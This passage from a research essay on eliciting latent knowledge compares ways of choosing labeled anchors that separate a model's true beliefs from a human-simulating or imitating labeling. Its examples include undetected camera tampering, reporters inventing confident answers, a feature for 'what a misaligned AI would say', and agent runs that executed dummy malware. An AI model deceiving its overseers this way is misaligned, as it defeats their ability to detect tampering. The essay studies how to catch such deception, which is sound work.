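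This limit is above one half only if *e* is less than *s*/2. If 6% of the pool is in dispute, the labeler must mislabel less than 3% of the pool. If a rival differs from the truth on only 1% of the pool, the labeler must mislabel less than 0.5%. The closer the rival is to the truth, the more accurate the labeler has to be before overall accuracy offers any reassurance.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest counting an answer as wrong only if a person finds some other answer unambiguously better. For anchors, this amounts to letting the labeler skip a statement. In the example, if the person skipped 45 of the 50 statements they would have got wrong and none of the 10 they would have got right, 10 of the remaining 15 labels would be correct. Skipping works for guesses but not for misconceptions, which people don't doubt. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also recommend mixing labels from people who are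 likely to make different mistakes with a small number of extremely careful labels, but this doesn't help with a misconception that everyone shares.

Some researchers disagree about how fundamental this problem is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected sufficiently powerful AI to learn the labeler's errors however the training was set up. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered errors a secondary problem, because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels. They also argued that any method that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would still work with a few wrong ones.

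For coherent labelings, the tolerance for wrong labels depends on how much more coherent the true labeling is than its rival. If the true labeling starts 20 bits ahead and the researcher assumes a 5% error rate, five more wrong labels than right ones would erase the lead.

### Labelers who know more

A better-informed labeler leaves fewer examples in dispute, but those that remain are harder. Suppose laypeople are wrong about 100 of 1,000 statements, and experts are wrong about only 10, all among those 100. An expert's label for one of the 100, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of favoring the truth over "what a layperson would say". But expert labels can't rule out "what an expert would say", which differs from the truth only on the 10 statements that experts get wrong.

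Researchers already use experts this way when they test methods. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). The model being studied knows more than one group of people and less than another. The method can use labels only from the less knowledgeable group, and the experts score the result. This shows whether the method can find correct answers that the less knowledgeable group would get wrong. Nobody could run the same test on a model that knows more than the experts.

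People can also know an answer because they arranged it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. A person watching checks three others, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is working. The operator knows it isn't and labels the example accordingly, so the label distinguishes the direct translator from a simulation of the observer.

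Some real datasets have labels of this kind. Canavan and colleagues used records of an AI agent running commands on a computer. The malicious records came from runs in which researchers had set the agent up to download and execute dummy malware, and Canavan and colleagues kept only the runs in which the agent succeeded. Nobody had to judge from the commands alone whether a record was malicious.

None of the operator's labels favors the direct translator, because the human simulator can improve too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a version that still uses human concepts but draws the best conclusions it can from the video and the actions. It checks for all 100 weaknesses instead of copying one observer, and it finds number 9. It misses the tampering only when the predictor has also missed it, and then the direct translator is wrong as well.

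The two reporters give different answers only when an attack depends on something humans don't understand. The example is an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report this attack, but the improved simulator wouldn't. A human operator couldn't have planned the attack, so it would have no label from an operator.

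AI assistants might extend what people understand. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. In another approach, AI systems split a question into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that such methods work perfectly, but find that an AI could still know things that people and their assistants hadn't learned with the same amount of computing power. A simulation of the best-informed person would then still fit every label. This could happen because training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one that can explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much less computing power to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

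Another proposal is to have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if it came from training a network. Such a model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people could use it to predict the video but not to label statements about the diamond.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples only have to be possible. Better labelers could still be useful in practice. Christiano, Cotra and Xu advise pushing AI assistance as far as possible, and they think that combining it with deliberately tricky cases has a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

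### Outcomes that become known later

Researchers can label some disputed examples by waiting to see what happens. If most people confidently expected a bill to pass and it failed, "The bill will pass" is a disputed example with a reliable label, as long as the model's training data ends before the vote.

The label helps only if the model could predict that the bill would fail. If the model also predicted that it would pass, the labeling that reflects its knowledge and the imitation both get the statement wrong, and the label counts equally against both. The operator's labels have the same weakness when the operator fools the predictor. The outcomes therefore need to come from a subject on which the model forecasts better than people do, and the researcher should still expect many of the labels not to help.

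Outcomes can also label only what eventually comes to light. In one of the vault examples, a thief hides the theft behind a screen showing a picture of the room. The screen later rips, so the later footage can be used to label the earlier question. If the thief had left no trace, there would be no such label. "What people will believe once the evidence is in" therefore matches every anchor of this type, which makes it another rival to the truth.

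### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, a proof can show that the experts were wrong, and a computer can check the proof. A recent case concerns how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply two large n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method takes about n³ operations. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

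Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described 2 as the goal mathematicians were approaching, and IFLScience reported that most experts thought it was attainable. By 2024 the best known method had an exponent of about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) has since written up in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4, and formalized the result so that a computer can check it.

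"The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2" is a false statement that experts believed, the kind of example that misconception collections lack. Labeling it also doesn't require anyone to judge a long proof. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the paper with the proof is 111 pages long, but there is a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. A person only has to confirm that the short formal statement at the start means the same thing as the English sentence.

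The wording of the anchor matters for the same reason. The formal statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply. The paper's theorem also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. The machine-checked proof can therefore support a statement about the exponent, but only the paper would support one about the exact minimum for 100-by-100 matrices. This difference matters because OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October, none of them machine-checked, after someone found a sign error.

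This anchor separates truth from expert belief only in a model that hasn't seen the result. In text from before the proof, experts expect 2, so a model imitating them labels the statement "true". A model trained on later text learns that experts now say 9/4, so imitating them gives the correct label, "false". The researcher therefore needs newer theorems for newer models.

As with the bill, the anchor works only if the model, even an older one, has some knowledge of the answer, and most models from before the proof probably had none. The best case would be a model that has just found a proof itself, before anyone has published it. Labs could collect such anchors by keeping some machine-checked results out of training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu similarly recommend training some reporters on data withheld from the predictor.

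Theorems also cover only mathematics. A candidate that labels surprising theorems correctly might still imitate experts on medical questions, where no program can check the answer.

### Questions that are hard to work out backward

Another idea from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* relies on the computation needed to imitate a human. The human simulator has to infer from the video what probably happened, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Some inferences of this kind are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. Questions on which the simulator's inference fails but the predictor has already worked out the answer would make good anchors, if the researcher could find them and somebody had recorded the answers.

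Encrypted messages don't provide suitable questions, because the predictor can't break the code either, so both reporters fail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu weren't sure that such questions exist. They still thought this approach was much more promising than the others they had considered, because they couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the direct translator a large enough advantage. The labels for such a dataset would have to come from a person who knew the answers in advance, such as whoever wrote an encrypted message.

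### Labels borrowed from easier questions

If nobody can label the disputed examples, the researcher can label easy ones and hope that the result carries over to the disputed ones. Mallen and colleagues tested this with the "quirky" models mentioned earlier, which learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. With "Bob" in an addition prompt, for example, the models accept the true sum with its first digit increased by one. When asked about capitals, they pick the region's largest city.

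The main experiment has three steps:

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and train a probe on the correct labels.
2. Apply the probe to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt.
3. Compare its score with a floor, the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts.

On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89%.

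CCS probes trained on the easy questions recovered 54%. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, they recovered only 15%, even with correct labels used to decide which group was the true one. The supposed advantage of CCS is that it can use unlabeled hard questions, but here it did much better without them.

This result is encouraging because the easy labels didn't distinguish the correct answer from what the model will say. In Alice's prompts, the two are the same on every training example, but the probes still mostly learned the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues looked only at questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, probes trained on Alice's labels still matched Alice's answers.

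Probes trained on the network's middle layers tended to match the truth, while those trained on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to the best score on the kind of questions it was trained on. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels for Bob's questions.

The results also depended on the style of the prompts. For the model Mistral 7B, varying it lowered the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. CCS trained on easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

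The setup is easier than the real problem in some respects. The models learned the correct answers during fine-tuning, even to hard questions, and Bob's answers mattered only when his name appeared. A model that predicts human text has to track what people believe almost everywhere, including in the easy questions used for training, so an imitation feature may be much easier for a probe to pick up than Bob's answers were.

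Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to find suspicious questions without labeling them. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, described the usual pattern statistically, and measured how far each new question departed from it. In 95% of comparisons, the best version ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's. Such a detector can't determine which answer is right, but it could help choose which questions a specialist should check.

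### When easy labels fail

Canavan and colleagues got worse results on data with a more noticeable competing feature. Their easy questions were comparisons between numbers. They used correct labels for these to train a probe directly, to add a second term to the CCS loss, and to weight the probes in the votes described earlier. The hard questions were political statements, comments from a news site, and math solutions in which a professor endorsed one of two answers at random.

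No method did well on all of them. On the political statements, every method except voting over principal components followed the speaker's leaning, including the probe trained on number comparisons. The news comments had two competing features, toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, the labels from every method but one, including voting, matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples.

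The partial success on political statements may have come more from having many different candidates than from how the vote was weighted, so the easy labels may not explain it. Canavan and colleagues tried two weightings, one based on easy questions and one based only on whether each probe agreed with the rest, and they report the success for votes over principal components in general.

Easy labels did help on the malicious commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe wasn't trained on the imbalanced set, so the imbalance couldn't bias it. With the smaller model, it scored only 0.67. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the unsupervised methods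 did poorly on this data even when it was balanced, partly because of features such as answer length.

Agreement between the rival labelings on easy questions may explain the failures with imitation, since people compare numbers correctly, but it doesn't explain the failures with the political statements or the comments. A speaker's politics have nothing to do with whether 61 is larger than 47, so a labeling based on political leaning should be right about half the time on number comparisons, and easy labels should rule it out.

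A more likely explanation is that training a new probe differs from choosing among existing candidates. The probe has thousands of weights, and number comparisons determine only some of them. The rest don't affect its answers about numbers but can make it respond to politics on political statements. If the researcher instead finds complete candidates on the political statements and then scores each one on number comparisons, the political labeling should score about 50%, and the researcher can rule it out. The weighted vote is closer to this method, but it keeps the poor candidates, which can outvote a good one.

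In the quirky models, by contrast, the candidates agreed on every easy question and the probe still found the truth. When the candidates agree on the easy questions, labels for those questions can't distinguish between them, however many are added. The outcome then depends on which feature is easier for the probe to read. The researcher can check for this before paying for any labels by counting the easy questions on which the candidates differ. If there are none, the labels should come from the hardest questions that the trusted source can still answer reliably.

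### Confidence on questions nobody can answer

Burns's fourth hypothesis, that researchers can pick out the truth without labels, relies on questions that only a model with superhuman knowledge could answer. People don't know the answers, so a feature that tracks what a person would say should give probabilities near one half, and one that tracks what the model believes should give probabilities near 0 or 1. The researcher could then tell the two features apart by their probabilities, without knowing which answers are right.

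In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that a simulated person might be confident and wrong. This is most likely when people have been deceived but think they have all the relevant information, as with the diamond on the video. Burns replied that the researcher picks the questions and can limit them to ones on which people clearly have no opinion. The reader agreed that this might work.

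The reply deals with the simple human simulator but not with the improved one, which combines human concepts with the best available inference and so can produce confident answers to questions on which no actual person has a view. Burns also considered a model that represents "what a misaligned AI would say", a feature whose answers would be just as confident as those of the truth feature. To tell these two features apart, Burns suggested checking which one's activations better predict where they disagree, on the theory that an AI has to keep track of its own lies.

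The CCS loss rewards confidence, so a probe trained on the unanswerable questions might become confident about them regardless of what it tracks. Training it on ordinary questions first and then testing it on the unanswerable ones avoids this, but Roger found that many CCS probes are overconfident on new questions too. The test can remove candidates with low confidence, but not those that are confident and wrong. A labeling based on Banana and Shed would pass, as would the flip of the truth, so the researcher still needs some easy anchors to remove such candidates.

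In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to find the direct translator and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group considered two situations that look identical on video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so these proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can also earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a situation that fits the video, then describing that situation. Its answers would be varied and definite but invented, and they would also pass Burns's test.

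Another proposal extends labels from visible cases to invisible ones. In its example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. A person can still see this happen on the ninth attempt, but on the tenth it happens between two frames. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change suddenly between similar situations, which in effect applies the ninth case's label to the tenth.

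This works only if situations that are similar in reality also look similar in the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the sentence but greatly changes what it describes. A graph that links similar statements has the same problem. But where a series of gradually harder cases exists, a sudden switch is a good reason to look closely at where it happens.

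If nobody can label a disputed example, the researcher can still act cautiously. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would train many different reporters and reject any plan if even one of them reports tampering. They expect that reporters which do well on checkable cases but fail elsewhere will mostly fail by giving the answer a person would give. An alarming answer that no person would have given therefore deserves attention, even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if the developers optimize the reporters to raise alarms or to differ from one another. Building a list by searching for rivals deliberately optimizes for difference. If the list still includes the flips, then for any plan at least one candidate will report tampering.

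## Disagreement-based choice compared with random choice in experiments

In theory, choosing anchors by disagreement can save many labels. One pool described earlier needed three anchors chosen this way or about 150 chosen at random. Experiments show large savings when researchers use the labels only to choose between a few finished candidates, but random choice is often just as good when they use the labels to train a model.

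### Diversify and Disambiguate

The closest published procedure to choosing between coherent labelings is Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) designed for training data that more than one rule can explain. For example, if every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds both get every training photo right. The label of one photo of a cow in the desert shows which classifier to keep.

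The method has four steps:

1. Collect labeled training data, plus unlabeled data that includes cases where the rules give different answers, such as cows on sand.
2. Train one network with several *heads*, which are final layers that each give their own answer. Every head has to get the labeled examples right.
3. At the same time, push the heads' answers on the unlabeled data toward statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. An optional extra term keeps a head from giving every unlabeled example the same answer.
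4. Score each unlabeled example by how far apart the heads' answers are. Label the highest-scoring examples and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues aimed to make the heads' answers independent because maximizing disagreement can produce two heads that always give opposite answers. Such heads rely on the same features, and each one's answer perfectly predicts the other's. The many easy labeled examples also help rule out a head that flips the answers, since it would get all of them wrong.

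Truth and imitation agree on most statements, so independence is a less suitable goal when they are the candidate labelings, unless the unlabeled data is balanced across all four combinations of truth and belief.

The score in step 4 is the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads, where fᵢ(x) is the probability that head i assigns to "true". If the heads give definite answers, each pair adds 1 when it disagrees and 0 when it agrees. With N heads, of which k answer "true", the score is therefore

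k(N − k)

Switching one more head to "true" changes the score by N − 2k − 1, which is positive while fewer than half the heads answer "true" and negative once half do. The score is therefore highest at an even split. With ten heads, it is 25 for a five-to-five split, 21 for seven to three and 9 for nine to one. The halving rule with equal weights gives the same ranking. An example on which every head outputs 0.5 scores zero, so the method also avoids examples on which the heads share the same uncertainty.

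### One chosen label or 32 random ones

By default, Lee and colleagues use two heads and 16 labels, which they found enough to identify the better head. They compared disagreement-based and random choice directly on pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a photo of a vehicle. In the training data, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the picture predicts the class. The unlabeled pictures mix the halves at random, and the vehicle determines the correct answer. Labeling the one highest-scoring picture was enough to pick the vehicle head, while with random pictures, 32 labels were enough.

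If both heads made no mistakes on what they had learned, random choice would need only two labels on average to tell them apart, because they would disagree on half the pictures. But the real heads make mistakes. If the vehicle head is right on 75% of the pictures, the digit head is right on 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then half of all random labels don't separate the heads, and a quarter of the rest match only the wrong head's prediction. The vehicle head is then ahead only 37.5% of the time after one random label, and about 97% of the time after 32. The highest-scoring pictures do better because both heads are confident about them, and the vehicle head is probably more reliable when it is confident.

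Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of random labels needed. To find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ,

2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a difference of 25 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, this is about 140 labels, so the formula is cautious. For a difference of one point it is about 88,000. That is far more than the 299 random anchors that remove a rival differing from a perfect candidate on 1% of the pool, because the formula allows for both heads making many other mistakes.

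In a larger test, the training photos showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. A similar test used photos of celebrities. With four labels, DivDis beat two methods that used 128. One added the labeled examples to its training data, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer.

Most of this saving comes from having only two candidates to choose between, rather than from choosing examples by disagreement. Even with randomly chosen examples, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the other two methods. Random choice also has a practical advantage, because the researcher can collect the labels before finding the candidates.

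The quality of the list of candidates matters even more. On the bird photos, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two independently trained networks and got 36.0%. Both networks had presumably learned to rely on the background, so there was no good one to select, whichever examples were labeled.

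DivDis can also miss the wanted labeling. In a test with pictures made of four parts, the best of four heads reached 53.4% accuracy when the correct label depended on the hardest part. Guessing would reach 50%, and the reported upper bound was 68.7%.

The gains are smaller on natural data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain, a tube used in treatment, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Using 16 labels, DivDis raised the AUROC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737.

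These tests all have reliable answer keys. A disputed picture of a bird or a truck has a clear right answer, unlike many disputed statements.

### Examples that models can't learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection strategies, including BALD, on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. They used five models and four datasets. The models started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool and received another 10% in each round. No strategy reliably beat random selection, and some did worse, although earlier studies had found such strategies effective on simpler tasks like recognizing digits.

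To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the entire labeled pool. For each example, they recorded the average probability the model gave to the correct answer during training, and how much that probability varied. In the VQA-2 dataset, both numbers were low for 25% to 30% of the examples, which means the model never learned them.

All 100 such examples sampled from VQA-2 and another dataset, GQA, fell into a few groups, which Karamcheti and colleagues call *collective outliers*. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something the picture didn't show. In GQA, they required several steps of reasoning or had more than one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

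The active strategies chose outliers first and turned to easier examples only when few outliers were left. Random selection picked outliers in proportion to their share of the pool. BALD should skip an example if every member of its committee is unsure, but here the committee was one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off. Its predictions on many outliers varied from run to run, which BALD scores as informative disagreement.

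Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the examples with the lowest product of average probability and variation. With half the pool removed, active selection at best needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still with a tenth removed. These results are strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but removing them this way isn't a usable remedy because finding them required labels for the whole pool.

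### Comparisons for language models and reward models

Most recent comparisons for language models use preference data, in which each label records which of two responses is better. The labels can train a *reward model*, which predicts such judgments, or they can train the language model itself, for example by *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models wrote responses to each prompt. A group of small networks predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on each rule's data. The table shows the gain over the model before this training, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

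| How the rule picks the pair | Average gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertainty about which response is better (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| A plausibly best and a plausibly worst response (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second count as significant. InfoMax, the rule most like choosing by disagreement, was therefore worse than random choice for DPO and about equal to it for reward models. The two rules that select pairs with a large gap did much better. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

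Melikidze and colleagues explain that a pair of responses with a large gap in quality gives a clearer training signal than a pair of similar quality. But such a pair would make a poor anchor, because every plausible candidate agrees on which response is better and the label doesn't separate them. The DPO result is therefore weak evidence against choosing anchors by disagreement. The reward-model result is more relevant, since a reward model has to learn which judgments are right. Disagreement brought no clear advantage there.

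Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection in DPO while the model being trained kept generating new responses. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, and ran each setup three times. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, they measured how often its responses beat those of its starting version:

| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
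|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With other combinations of model and judge, neither method was consistently better, and each cycle took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random selection. Active selection did help in some unstable runs. With a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. But in another setup, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

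This study doesn't test the halving rule either. The active method first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable. Among those, it picked the pairs in which the model most strongly favored one response, which is close to the opposite of choosing disputed examples.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests different disagreement scores more directly. Its reward models scored the behavior of simulated robots and other agents in 12 tasks, such as walking and finding a way through a maze. Each model could receive 60 labels from a simulated judge that sometimes erred. Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of representing the model's uncertainty and three rules for selecting the pair to label, which were the most information gain (the BALD formula), the most disagreement, and the highest entropy. Only information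 gain matched or beat random selection with all five representations.

This is probably because the simulated judge errs most often when two behaviors are almost equally good. Candidates that differ only slightly can give opposite verdicts on such a pair, so a rule that counts only verdicts gives the pair a high disagreement score. Information gain gives such pairs a low score.

When the labels came from many different people, none of the five methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in what people prefer, which a single reward model can't represent.

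*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports better results for active selection. It tested reward models on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Labels were collected in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The paper's method consistently beat the alternatives it was compared with. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked poorly at first but eventually did almost as well as the paper's method. A rule from classical experimental design did well early and then stopped improving. The paper's method combines elements of both rules. These results suggest that uncertainty is a poor guide until the model has been trained on some labels.

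The best examples to label also depend on the model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two language models on the same three selections of preference data and found that the models needed different data to do well. Anchors chosen to separate one model's candidates may therefore be less useful for another's. The paper also predicts that all active methods will perform similarly when the labels are very noisy.

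### Disputed statements without an answer

The visual questions and the near-ties suggest the same problem with choosing examples by disagreement. Candidates disagree when they represent different concepts, but also on ambiguous, garbled or unanswerable examples, where each candidate's answer may be effectively random.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 statements and the two remaining candidates are truth and imitation. They disagree on 10 statements that have a definite answer. Another 250 statements have no definite answer, a share similar to that of the outliers in VQA-2. If the candidates' labels for these 250 are unrelated, they disagree on about 125 of them. Only 10 of the roughly 135 statements they disagree on, or about 7%, can then show which candidate is right.

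If the source has to label every statement, the other 125 make the labels much less reliable for identifying truth. Out of 16 disputed statements picked at random, only about one would be useful. With one correct label and 15 arbitrary ones, truth matches more labels than a rival does only 60% of the time, counting half of the ties. The result could be worse if the source labels matters of opinion according to their own politics, because those labels might all favor the same rival.

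If the source can reject statements, choosing by disagreement still helps a lot. The source reads about 12 disputed statements on average before reaching a useful one, compared with the 91 it would read if it went through the whole pool in random order.

The candidates' confidence could in principle separate the two kinds of dispute. Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods are less confident when a question has no answer. They mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to be done, rewritten so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between.

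Their measure, *relative confidence*, compares how widely the two sets of scores are spread:

½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

G is the math scores, P is the political claim scores, Var is the variance and μ is the average. The measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% as the political scores get closer to the average math score.

Every label-free method and every method that used labels from easier questions scored below 60% with Llama 3.1 70B. If the political and math scores have the same average, 60% means that the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the math scores. Some of the methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems, so they were good at recognizing correct solutions, but they were almost as confident about claims that had no correct answer.

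CCS failed differently, by giving clearly different scores to the math solutions and the political claims. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic and made this failure more likely.

They measured the confidence of individual methods, not disagreement between candidates. Two candidates can easily both confidently give a political claim opposite labels. DivDis gives such a claim the highest possible score, and BALD can't filter it out.

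### Filters and what they cost

Letting the source reject examples is the simplest filter. It takes reading time, and it works only if the source can recognize when a question has no answer.

The researcher can also remove outliers in groups. Outliers tend to cluster, and disagreement-based rules pick them early, so the first batch often reveals the clusters. If most of that batch is opinions about taxes, the researcher can drop similar statements before choosing the next batch. But this may also remove factual claims about taxes, including a true one that a party denies.

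A third option is to train a classifier to recognize unanswerable examples, which requires a starting set of them. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest this for visual questions. For statements, these labels should be easier to collect than anchors, because a person can often tell that a claim is a matter of opinion without knowing any facts about it. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for the math problems and a target of 0.5 for the political claims, and the probe gave the political claims moderate scores, as it should. That test was easy, though, because the two kinds of text look very different. A classifier trained on those examples might learn to recognize politics instead of unanswerable questions.

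Karamcheti and colleagues also suggest learning which examples are learnable as labels come in. This takes far more labels than a researcher with 16 anchors has. It is also risky when the competing labelings are truth and imitation, because a true statement that most people get wrong is hard to predict from ordinary examples. A filter for learnability might therefore remove the statements that separate the two.

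Choosing examples by information gain instead of plain disagreement requires no extra labels, and Zhou and Biyik's results favor it. However, information gain depends on candidates being unsure when they should be, and many CCS probes are overconfident.

### An experiment on CCS and ICM

Burns, Farquhar, Wen and their colleagues didn't compare chosen anchors with random ones on the labelings that CCS and ICM find. Canavan and colleagues didn't either, although they used correct labels for the hard questions to orient some probes and to train others that served as upper limits. The comparison would be cheap to run, because the existing datasets have answer keys. The topic experiment with Alice, who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, would be a good place to start:

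1. Make three pools in which company texts are 50%, 10% and 1% of the total.
2. Find candidates by running CCS and ICM from many starting points. Add the flips, merge duplicates and check that the list includes both the truth and Alice's labeling.
3. Choose anchors in four ways: at random from the pool, at random from the disputed texts, by the halving rule and by information gain.
4. Reveal the correct labels one at a time. After each, record which candidate is ahead and how accurate it is on company texts kept out of the pool. Repeat with many random orders.
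5. Replace a quarter of each pool with texts that fit neither topic. Run the comparison once with arbitrary labels for these texts and once with a source that rejects them, counting each rejection as a text read.

If the only candidates were the true labeling, Alice's labeling and the flips of both, the halving rule would always need two anchors, one company text and one other text. Random choice would need about 3 on average in the first pool, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. The halving rule would therefore have almost no advantage over random choice on the original data, where half the texts are about companies. Real candidates make mistakes, so all of these numbers would be higher, as they were for random labels in the test with digits and vehicles.

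The last step would test the outlier explanation. If chosen anchors do worse than random ones only when the source must label every text, then unanswerable texts are the cause, and the remedy is to let the source reject them. If chosen anchors do worse even in the original pools, the more likely cause is the candidates' own mistakes, which can make an ordinary text look disputed.
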